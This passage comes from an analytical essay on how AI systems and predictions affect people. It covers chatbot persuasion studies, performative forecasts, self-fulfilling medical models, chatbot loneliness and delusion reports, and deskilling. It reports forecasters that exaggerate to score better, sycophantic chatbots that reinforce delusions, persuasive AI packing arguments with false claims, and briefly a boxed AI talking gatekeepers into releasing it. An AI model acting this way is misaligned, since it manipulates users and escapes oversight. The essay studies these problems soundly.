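The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have written at any point in their own conversations, but the coaching did not reliably make them more persuasive.

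When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per message, while the unrestricted AI wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly. The limits also reduced the AI's checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false.

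Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows that someone who wants a conviction has picked the evidence, so thirty more facts on the same side would sway her only if such facts would be hard to find about an innocent defendant. The participants, by contrast, seem to have treated the number of facts as a sign of the strength of the case. The researchers also consider other explanations, such as that a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular reader.

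The researchers also measured donations, because a questionnaire records opinions rather than actions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence, compared with a conversation about something unrelated. This is good evidence that text alone can change behaviour, but participants could give at most £1, and many donors were probably happy to have given.

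The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the donation participants received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

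An effect that fades in months can still matter if the decision comes soon. A donor who loses enthusiasm does not get her 21 pence back, and a vote or an order to raise a gate also stands after the person's opinion shifts back. Persuasion is also easier when people are close to changing sides. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

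All these participants had volunteered for paid studies, and they talked to strangers. The researchers also told the AI what to argue, so the experiments measure how much a chatbot can help someone who wants to persuade people. They don't show whether a chatbot would push its users in any particular direction if nobody had told it to persuade them.

### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

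A prediction can change what people do even if nobody is trying to persuade them. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that charges a customer a high interest rate because it estimates that she is likely to default on her loan. The high rate makes her more likely to default. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts.

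Write $\theta$ for the settings of a predictive model, $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases that the world produces once people act on the model's predictions, and $\ell(z; \theta)$ for the model's error on a case $z$. The settings $\theta_S$ are stable if

$$\theta_S = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_S)}\, \ell(z; \theta)$$

This means that in the world that the model has helped to create, no other settings would predict better. The settings $\theta_O$ are optimal if

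$$\theta_O = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(z; \theta)$$

Here each candidate faces the world that it would itself create. A model can therefore score well by making the world easier to predict.

Developers often retrain a model on recent data, use it for a while, and retrain it again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process settles on a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

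The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how much the data can change when the settings change. $\gamma$ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around its lowest point, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the error can change as the settings or the data change. If the model predicts a single number and its error is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, then $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2. The condition becomes $\varepsilon < 1$, so raising the forecast by one point has to move the outcome by less than one point.

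Suppose the share of depositors who withdraw their money from a bank each week is 4% plus half the share the newspaper forecast. If the newspaper first forecasts 0% and then updates its forecast each week to match the previous week's withdrawals, it will publish 4%, 6%, 7%, 7.5% and so on, approaching 8%. If depositors respond three times as strongly to the forecast, it will publish 4%, 10%, 19%, 32.5%, and the forecasts will keep rising until all the depositors have withdrawn their money.

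Retraining may never settle if any of the conditions fails, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, repeats the warning. For example, if drivers avoid a road whenever a traffic forecast predicts a jam there, the road will be clear. The next forecast then predicts a clear road, so drivers return and cause a jam.

Stability also tells us nothing about whether the outcome is good. Suppose the bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast of failure is below 30%. At 30% or more, depositors rush to withdraw, and the chance of failure is 99%. A forecast of 5% is accurate, and so is a forecast of 99%. If the true chance is $q$ and the forecaster announces exactly that, the expected squared error is

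$$q(1-q)^2 + (1-q)q^2 = q(1-q)$$

| Published forecast | Chance that the bank fails | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.0099 |

A forecaster rewarded for accuracy therefore does better by announcing the run, because a bank that is almost certain to fail is easier to predict than one that will probably survive. The reward favours whichever outcome is more predictable, so if depositors were calmer and a high forecast led to failure only 60% of the time, the error would be 0.24 and the forecaster would do better to announce 5%.

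Whether a forecaster would take advantage of this depends on how it selects its forecasts. If its developers retrain it on past data and it starts at 5%, it will stay there, because the data never include a run. If it starts at 40%, the bank will probably fail, and retraining will push the forecast up to 99%, even if nobody intended that. A forecaster that compares the scores it would get from different forecasts, accounting for how each would affect depositors, will choose 99% wherever it starts. That makes it an agent, which Scientist AI's training is meant to prevent.

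Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study a smoother bank run, in which a forecast of $p$ leads to a run with probability

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate here. The expected squared error is 0.09 for both 10% and 90%, but the forecaster can reduce it to 0.054 by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the true chance 94.6%. The forecaster exaggerates because doing so frightens more depositors and makes the outcome more predictable.

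Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is common. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly accurate, unless it is an extreme one such as 0% or 100%. For questions with two possible outcomes, they can design scoring rules that make the inaccuracy as small as they like, if there is a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. They also prove that no scoring rule can do this for three or more outcomes. They assume the forecaster knows exactly how the public will respond. A real one would make mistakes about the public, but it could still learn from experience that dramatic forecasts tend to come true.

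### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Hospitals use predictions to decide whom to treat, so a prediction can come true because a doctor acted on it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to limit it to patients who will probably live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate. It correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withholds radiotherapy from the patients it would have helped.

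The following numbers are invented, and assume that radiotherapy does nothing for survival with slow-growing tumours:

| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Alive after six months if everyone gets radiotherapy | 70 | 40 |
| Alive after six months if only the slow-growing group gets it | 70 | 20 |

Although twenty more patients die, a common measure of the model's performance rises from 0.65 to 0.75. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting a tie as half. It rises because the hospital has widened the difference between the groups that the model tells apart. Anyone who checked only this measure would conclude that the model was working well.

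"Accurate" here means that the model ranks patients well. Another kind of accuracy, calibration, means that about 40% of the patients given a 40% chance of survival do survive. In the example, a calibration check would show that something had changed, since only 20% of the patients with fast-growing tumours now survive, but it would not show whether the change was good. Suppose a different model predicts heart attacks, and doctors give an effective drug to the patients it marks as high-risk. Fewer of them have heart attacks than the model predicted, so it looks less accurate because the drug worked. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting, a model that is perfectly calibrated before and after doctors begin to use it has not helped with any decision. Either the doctors treat everyone as before, or they changed the treatment only for patients to whom the change makes no difference.

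The radiotherapy case is hypothetical, and the proofs cover a simple setting in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses one yes-or-no feature. The simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues produced harmful models without extreme assumptions, but they do not show how often hospitals use such models. The general situation is real, though, since doctors have scores for small cell lung cancer that are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment.

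*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* adds that the harm can grow over time. Suppose a hospital refuses an artificial lung to any group of patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The technology may improve until it would save many of them, but the hospital won't find out because it never tries it on them. A prediction can also keep doctors from learning whether it was right when it makes no difference to the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* discusses predictions that change only how the outcome comes about. If a doctor withdraws treatment because she expects a patient to die, and he would have died even with treatment, she still never finds out that she was right.

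*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking for patients whose doctors treated them despite a bad prediction. This would help, but doctors may ignore a prediction because they can see that the patient is stronger than his records suggest. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that randomly gives some doctors access to the model and compares how all the patients fare. Such a trial measures how the predictions affect patients, and no measure of accuracy can replace it.

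### What recommendation engines measure

Lanier raised the same problem about recommendation engines in 2014. An engine suggests books based on what other people chose, but those people often chose from its suggestions, so its data record the effects of its own advice. He thought such an engine would turn into "a system that measures which manipulations work", and that only an "observatory" of people it had never influenced could show what readers actually like.

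Suppose a shop sells two novels, and half its customers would choose each if left alone. If the shop's recommendation engine recommends one, 80% of customers choose it. The first few customers happen to buy the novel about a lighthouse, so the engine recommends it. From then on, 80% of customers appear to prefer that novel, so retraining the engine on their purchases doesn't change its recommendation. If the first customers had bought the other novel, the engine would have recommended that one just as successfully. Either way, it predicts 80% of purchases correctly, but it could have predicted only half if it had made no recommendation.

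Lanier's claim that nobody can tell measurement from manipulation seems too strong. The shop could switch off the recommendations for a random tenth of its customers and see what they buy, much as a hospital could withhold a model from some of its doctors. If those customers split evenly between the novels, the engine accounts for the difference between 50% and 80%. But Lanier is right that this test would not reveal anyone's original taste, because these customers have spent years following recommendations elsewhere, and the combined effect of all those engines is hard to measure.

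He did not think the result had to be sinister. People have always bought books for poor reasons, and he expected mass incompetence rather than machines taking over. He was more worried that people tend to accept what a program tells them about themselves, since they have nothing to compare it with.

### The objection that people still choose

The judge, the depositors and the book buyers all make their own decisions. One could therefore object that information doesn't steer anybody, since it only gives people reasons they are free to ignore. The objection has some merit as a point about responsibility, since the judge could have adopted a stricter standard of proof and is partly at fault for not doing so.

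But a person can choose freely while somebody else controls what she will choose. One way to check for such control is to change only the aims of whoever supplies the information. If the prosecutor designs the test, the judge convicts 60 defendants. If a neutral investigator designs a perfect test, the judge convicts 30. A defence lawyer would design a test that revealed nothing, and the judge would convict nobody. The judge makes every decision herself, and the law and the defendants stay the same, yet the designer can set the number of convictions anywhere from 0 to 60.

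The prosecutor also steers the judge in the narrower, contested sense, because the judge would reject half of her convictions if she had an accurate picture of each defendant. The depositors are harder to classify. Once the newspaper has published a forecast of 99%, the bank is about to fail, and a depositor who withdraws her money is acting sensibly on a true belief. Even if she understands that the forecast caused the run, she should still withdraw. Teaching depositors to think more carefully about forecasts would not save the bank unless most of them could agree to leave their money in.

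The objection also does not account for people who do not get to choose. The innocent defendants did not pick the test, and the cancer patients may never learn that a model influenced their treatment.

Norbert Wiener gave a reason to expect that being free to reject a machine's advice protects people least when the machine is most capable. He compared such machines to a clever Greek slave with a Roman master. The master needs the slave to be intelligent enough to be useful but also obedient, and Wiener wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". The master can reject any piece of advice, but if he could tell which advice to reject, he would have much less need of the slave.

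Wiener offered no historical evidence for this. The comparison is also imperfect because a slave has aims of his own and a forecaster may not. The recent experiments make it somewhat more convincing, since people who talked to persuasive chatbots were poor at noticing false claims, as Skitka's students were at catching wrong prompts.

Choice protects people better when they have a second source with different aims. If the defence could run a perfect test on the 60 defendants whom the prosecutor's test marked as guilty, the 30 innocent ones would go free. It is less clear that a second chatbot would protect a voter in this way. Each participant in the 2026 experiments heard only one side in a conversation. A voter who cannot spot the false claims on one side may not do much better with twice as many claims to judge.

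People can also stop talking to a chatbot, and most of the effect of a single conversation is gone after some months. Someone who consults the same chatbot every day would not have months away from it. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

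## Whether information can harm when nobody acts on it

Someone who talks to a chatbot every day may become lonelier, or come to believe strange things, without following any advice it gave. If so, checking only what people do with a machine's output will miss some of the harm. A harm doesn't depend on action if it would remain even when everyone behaved as they would have without the output. For example, the terror of a resident who sees a flood forecast too late to leave would remain, so it doesn't depend on action.

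### Bostrom's list of information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, so a flood forecaster that is always wrong poses no information hazard, even if its errors lead to damage. It also excludes orders, such as a dictator's command to invade a country, because the harm comes from the command rather than from any information it conveys.

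Bostrom himself separates harm that works by changing behaviour from direct psychological harm. Applying the test to some of his main types gives this table:

| Hazard | Example | Would the harm remain if nobody acted differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy | Spies obtain the blueprints of a weapon | No |
| Knowing too much | A regime punishes people who know an embarrassing secret | No |
| Information asymmetry | Only sellers know which used cars are bad, so buyers won't pay enough for good ones | No |
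| Ideological | A believer learns that his scripture tells him to drink sea water | No |
| Disappointment | A dying mother learns that her son died in a war | Yes |
| Spoiler | A football fan hears the score before watching the match | Yes |
| Neuropsychological | Flashing images cause seizures | Yes |
| Belief-constituted value | Someone learns a thing she wanted never to know | Yes, on some theories of welfare |
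| Embarrassment | Other people learn an awkward fact about someone | Partly |

The second row shows why the test has to hold everyone's behaviour fixed, not just the recipient's. When Stalin's wife died in 1932, apparently by suicide, officials blamed appendicitis. The people who had found her body were in grave danger even if they kept quiet, because the regime might act against them.

Seizures caused by flashing images are the clearest case of harm without action. In 1997 a Japanese cartoon showed an explosion with a strobe effect, and ambulances took 685 children to hospital. The television only displayed pictures, and nobody had to decide anything for the children to fall ill. But the light itself caused the harm, and meaningless flashes would have had the same effect. The harder cases are those where the output's content harms people.

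Bostrom also lists an AI hazard, in which a very capable system that can only exchange text with its human gatekeepers persuades them to let it out. The harm depends on the gatekeepers acting on what the system tells them, so this is not a case of information causing harm when nobody acts on it.

### Bad news and the right not to know

The mother in the table is on her deathbed, and if a letter about her son arrives before she dies, she spends her last days in despair. Bostrom points out that in other cases people will hear the bad news eventually. An early report then only adds to the time they spend knowing it. If a resident reads at six that the river will flood her house at midnight, the forecast causes her six more hours of dread, but it does not cause the flood.

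Genetic testing for Huntington's disease offers better evidence than an imagined letter. The disease gradually damages movement, thinking and mood, usually from mid-adulthood, and has no cure. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. A direct test has existed since 1993, according to *Improving follow up after predictive testing in Huntington’s disease*. It detects the mutation with certainty, although *A Systematic Review of the Psychological Implications of Genetic Testing* notes that a narrow range of results does not show whether the person will fall ill.

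*Psychosocial Impacts of Huntington's Disease on Individuals, Relatives and Family Systems* summarises findings that testing can give people certainty and let them plan their lives and finances, but may also increase hopelessness or suicidal thoughts. Partners report more distress and hopelessness too. Planning helps people through the actions they take, while hopelessness can hurt someone who changes nothing. Suicide, the worst outcome, is itself an act, so it is not an example of information causing harm without action. Low mood after testing seems more common in the early stages of the disease than later, possibly either because people adjust or because the disease impairs their insight into their condition.

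People who avoid the test don't necessarily avoid the distress. *Psychological interventions for individuals affected by Huntington’s disease* reports that people at risk often have elevated depression and anxiety, partly because they don't know whether they carry the mutation. Write $D(p)$ for a person's distress when she thinks her chance of having the mutation is $p$. Before the test, $p$ is one half, and afterwards it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The test therefore changes her expected distress by

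$$\tfrac{1}{2} D(1) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(0) - D(\tfrac{1}{2})$$

Suppose a woman is considering a test for a disease, and good and bad results are equally likely. Her distress would be 8 after a bad result and 1 after a good one, for an average of 4.5. If uncertainty has her distress at 6 now, she can expect to feel better after the test, although half the people in her position will feel worse. If she rarely thinks about the disease and her distress is only 2, she can expect to feel worse. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the same true information can relieve one person and harm another before either acts on it.

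This supports letting people decide for themselves, which is part of what defenders of a "right not to know" want. The right is hard to protect within a family. If a woman's paternal grandfather had Huntington's and she tests positive, her father almost certainly carries the mutation too, even if he has refused to be tested. A program that filled in family trees could show him this without a test of his blood.

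Some defenders would say that the program wrongs the father even if he takes the news calmly. Bostrom similarly allows that knowing could be bad for him in itself, if welfare consists in getting what you want and he has a basic wish not to know. Otherwise, the right not to know mainly protects him from distress, and its importance depends on how much the news would cause.

### Comforting falsehoods

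Suppose a mother's son is dead, and a machine writes her cheerful letters in his name. She never suspects and dies happy. If only experience matters to welfare, the letters did her good. But Bostrom notes that on some theories a life goes worse if the person is ignorant of important facts about its central concerns, even if she feels better for it. On such a theory, the letters harmed her in one respect from the moment she believed them, although the comfort they gave her may have outweighed that harm.

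Desire-based theories fall in between. The mother wants her son to be alive, not merely to believe that he is, so his death is bad for her even if she never hears of it. The letters harm her further only if she also wants to know the truth.

A choice between two futures for one's child illustrates the appeal of the view that deception is bad in itself. The child would feel exactly the same in both, but in one her friends love her and in the other they secretly despise her. Most people would choose the first. In the 1970s, the philosopher Robert Nozick made a related point famous with an imaginary machine that gives people any experiences they like.

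Someone who thinks only experience matters can answer that real deceptions tend to come out, so we have learned to fear them, and the fear persists even in an example where the deception is never discovered. That may explain part of the intuition, but it is less convincing for people who have thought carefully about that condition and still choose the real friends. They could, however, be choosing the life they admire more rather than the one that is better for the child. I doubt that examples alone can settle this, because the two sides disagree about whether something can be bad for a person without changing how her life feels.

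The dispute matters for companion chatbots. If a chatbot tells a lonely man that it loves him, and he believes it and is happy, one side sees no harm unless he later feels worse. The other side already sees a harm if the claim is false. Neither side needs to worry much about trivial errors, such as a wrong count of the countries in Africa.

### Beliefs that wrong someone

Machines also produce information about people who never see it. A restaurant's booking program might mark a customer as a likely bad tipper because of his race. Suppose the waiter reads this and believes it, but serves the customer exactly as he serves everyone else.

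Basu, in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, holds that a racist belief can itself wrong the person it is about. Her hardest case is the "supposedly rational racist", whose belief fits the evidence. Racism has shaped the world for so long that the evidence may sometimes favour a racist belief. A waiter who expects a customer to tip badly because of the customer's race need not have misread the statistics, and the customer may really be a bad tipper. Basu answers that belief is subject to moral norms as well as norms of evidence, so a belief that fits the evidence can still violate a moral norm.

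She recognises that this conflicts with the common assumption that we have moral duties only where we have voluntary control. The waiter can't decide to believe that the customer tips well, the way he could decide to smile at him.

David Enoch and Levi Spectre reject her view in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"). Their examples include someone who believes that you are drinking again and someone who takes you for a caterer at an event. They first separate the belief from everything connected with it. In the waiter's case, we may be reacting to the contempt we suspect behind his belief, or to how he would treat the customer on a busy night. Enoch and Spectre think that once we set such things aside, the belief itself wrongs nobody, and that something else must explain why it seems to.

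Their method is right for this question because it holds behaviour fixed, but it is hard to carry out. A waiter who believes this about a customer but feels no contempt for him, and would never treat him differently, is so unusual that our reactions to such a waiter may be unreliable.

Even if Basu is right, her argument has limited force against the program. A program may not believe anything, so an unread mark in its database may wrong nobody in her sense. Once the waiter reads the mark, the wrong is in his belief, which the program has helped to cause. A wrong also isn't always a harm. A trespasser who walks through your garden and leaves no trace wrongs you, but you may be no worse off.

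### Loneliness and dependence

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran the largest recent trial on chatbots and loneliness. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

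People with either voice ended slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people with text. The difference in loneliness was a few hundredths of a point on a scale from 1 to 4. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their own topics. Random assignment doesn't fully protect these comparisons from bias, because the researchers adjusted for daily time spent with the chatbot, which the assignment itself affected. Voice users spent about six minutes a day with it, and text users just over four.

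The more alarming result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But this is a correlation. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the long conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the trial's pre-registered questions, which concerned the type of chatbot and the topic, not the amount of use.

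Over the four weeks, participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial can't separate the chatbot's effects from those of holidays or the season, as *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) also notes. The average participant used the chatbot for about five minutes a day and the heaviest user for 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to one for hours.

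Loneliness is a feeling, so it could count as harm without action. But if a man becomes lonely because he talks to a chatbot instead of calling his friends, the harm comes from a change in his behavior. Fang and colleagues' measure of emotional dependence includes distress at being separated from the chatbot. That distress is closer to harm without action, although a person first has to use the chatbot enough to miss it.

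### Delusions

Since 2025, journalists and doctors have described people whose delusions began or worsened during long conversations with chatbots. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review for psychiatrists, stresses that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the reports cannot show that chatbots cause psychosis.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at one American medical centre. They found 28 people (0.013%) with a psychotic disorder that chatbot use had apparently made worse. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and triggered symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

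The true number could be much higher, because the search only found cases in which a clinician had written about the chatbot. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Bergson and colleagues think their own figure agrees with this estimate, but the support is weak because OpenAI's figure is five times as high and measures something different. They also note that 24 cases came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. But more people were using chatbots by then, and doctors had more reason to ask about them.

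Individual cases are just as hard to interpret:

- Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice, but drugs had brought on the episode.
- Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers. The thousands of messages began three months before she reached hospital, but she also arrived with a fever and had not slept for a week.
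- Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who began spending most evenings with a chatbot after doctors had already diagnosed psychosis.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed about 391,000 messages from 19 users. Nine had developed pseudoscientific theories about subjects such as faster-than-light travel, and nine had discussed whether the AI was sentient. The study included only users for whom something had gone wrong, so it can't show how often such conversations end badly.

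A chatbot could plausibly harm a user who never acts on what it says, by agreeing with him until he becomes delusional. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a user who reasons correctly while talking to a chatbot that tends to agree with him. In the model, restricting the chatbot to true statements makes delusions less common but doesn't eliminate them.

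True statements could make someone too confident in a belief. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that he has discovered a new law of physics, which is odds of 1 to 9. A chatbot gives him six true facts that fit his theory. If he treats each fact as if it were chosen at random and doubles his odds each time, he ends at 64 to 9, or about 88%. But the chatbot would have found six such facts whether or not the theory was right, so they should barely have changed his confidence.

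A chatbot user who becomes convinced that he is in danger and lies awake in fear suffers even if he never leaves his room. If he stops taking his medication because the chatbot's replies support the decision, the harm comes through an act. Case reports describe both kinds of harm, but researchers cannot yet tell from the evidence how much of either the chatbots caused.

### Lost skills

There is stronger evidence that using AI can leave people worse at working without it, at least for a few minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people in total. Some participants had an AI assistant that would give them the answers, and the rest worked without one. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

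| Task | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and participants with the AI could meet this requirement by asking it for answers. Attention checks and this rule together removed 26% of the people without AI but only 3% of those with it, so the comparison group lost more of its weaker members. In the second experiment, the researchers screened participants with a test they took before they had access to the AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer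 statistically reliable.

In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this is only a correlation. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar correlation with logic puzzles. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after 10 to 15 minutes of work and don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

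The evidence from experienced professionals is less consistent. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before their clinics introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections, including that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that the number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly.

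*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used such an AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had the AI, 26.7% while they had it and 27.2% after losing it. The difference between before and after could easily be chance. This doesn't refute the Polish result, because the AI had not helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much. The statistical uncertainty is also large enough to hide a moderate loss of skill.

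Suppose a doctor has become worse at finding adenomas without AI, but her AI works perfectly and has always been available so far. Her patients have lost nothing yet. If the AI is unavailable for 20 of her next 1,000 examinations, a drop of six percentage points in her detection rate means about one more patient leaves with an adenoma she would once have found. Until then, her loss of skill puts patients' health at risk but hasn't harmed it. Someone who thinks being good at difficult things is part of a good life could say she is already worse off, even if no patient ever suffers.

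Either way, loss of skill is not a case of information causing harm when nobody acts on it. The doctor loses her skill because she searches the screen less carefully than she used to, and she would presumably keep it if she behaved as before. This harm is still easy to overlook because no single recommendation causes it. Every mark the AI puts on the screen could be correct, and she could be right to act on each one.

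### Whether reading is already a use

One could object that none of these harms happens without action, because reading a letter and talking to a chatbot are ways of using information. This is true if reading counts as action, but then the objection, like Weaver's claim that all communication affects conduct, rules out almost nothing.

A better response compares two outputs that people use in the same way. The mother opens an envelope and reads one page whether the letter says that her son is safe or dead. Her reading is the same in both cases, so it can't explain why only one letter leaves her in despair. The same reasoning applies to two people who attend the same clinic and hear opposite results from a Huntington's test.

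Researchers could randomly assign people to a flattering chatbot or one that disagrees when it should, and have both groups talk for the same amount of time. If only the flattering version strengthened delusions, its content would be responsible. If both versions made people equally lonely, the likely cause would be the time spent talking, and a video game might have the same effect. Fang and colleagues varied the chatbot's manner but let the time vary too, so their trial can't show whether content or time is responsible.

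### Harm from running the machine

Some harm would remain even if nobody read the output. A computer that draws 500 watts uses 12 kilowatt-hours a day whatever its screen shows. If a power station burns coal to supply it, the pollution does harm however people respond to the output. But an electric heater of the same power would cause the same pollution. The pollution is a reason to care how many computers people run and what powers them, but it isn't evidence about whether information is dangerous.

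In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom raised the possibility that a very capable AI might predict people's behavior by simulating their minds in enough detail that the simulations might be conscious and able to suffer. Unlike the pollution, this harm would depend on what the machine computed. It would not be an information hazard, however, because it would not come from spreading information.

A program could help a city of 10,000 people plan for floods by running 1,000 simulations of how each resident would react. If each simulated resident could feel fear, the program would create up to ten million frightened minds to produce one evacuation map, and this harm would occur even if the city never used the map.

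An ordinary planning program gives no reason for this worry. It might represent a resident by an address, a walking speed and a rule such as "leave when the water reaches the door", and hardly anyone thinks that following such a rule involves fear. The worry applies only if a computation can be conscious and the program simulates people in enough detail to produce consciousness. Sceptics about conscious computation point out that a simulated storm doesn't make anybody wet. Their opponents reply that a simulated calculation is a real calculation, and that fear may be like calculation in this respect. Even if the opponents are right, a program may be able to predict a crowd very well without simulating any one person in detail.

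## Whether to control the information or its use

Most of the harm governments try to prevent still results from someone's actions. Suppose an engineering program maps the weak points in a port city's flood barrier. Repair crews use the map to decide what to fix first, an insurer uses it to set a premium, and a saboteur could use it to choose where to drill. The city can either withhold the map or share it and guard the barrier.

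### Guarding the barrier or withholding the map

One reason to guard the barrier rather than restrict the map is that the map has many honest uses. A clerk who receives a request for it usually can't tell a repair crew from a saboteur, and refusing everyone leaves the weak points unrepaired. A saboteur also needs a boat, tools, some skill and several hours beside the gates, and each of these gives the police a chance to stop him. A guard works just as well against someone who learned about the weak points from a retired engineer. Narayanan and Kapoor reasoned this way about phishing emails, and Lanier about drones.

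The case for withholding the map is that the city can't take it back once it is published. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing has a 10% chance of leading to an attack that does 100 units of harm and a 90% chance of bringing only a benefit of 5 units. The expected value of publishing is then $0.9 \times 5 - 0.1 \times 100 = -5.5$. If the city could learn within a year whether an attack would follow, it could wait and publish only if none would. If the delay reduced the benefit to 4, the expected value of waiting would be $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$. But if the city could withdraw the map at the first sign of an attack and limit the harm to 10, publishing at once would be worth 3.5, almost as much as waiting.

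An AI company that runs a model on its own computers can change the model's answers overnight. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine those answers, it can't recall the copies other people have downloaded, and those people can retrain their copies to answer requests the original refused.

If one chatbot user in a million is dangerous, 100 million users include 100 dangerous people, and people often argue that this is too many users for anyone to watch. But ten times as many users also means ten times as many honest ones who benefit, so a large number of users isn't enough reason for a company to refuse requests. The number matters mainly because guards have limited capacity. A harbour patrol that can check 50 suspicious boats a month can check all of them if there are 20, but only a quarter of them if there are 200.

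Some uses also happen where nobody can observe them. Police who can patrol a barrier can't watch somebody in a kitchen deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

### The mushroom guide and the aeronautical chart

In 1988, two American mushroom enthusiasts picked, cooked and ate wild mushrooms after using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to judge which were safe. Both needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, the book's American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the text.

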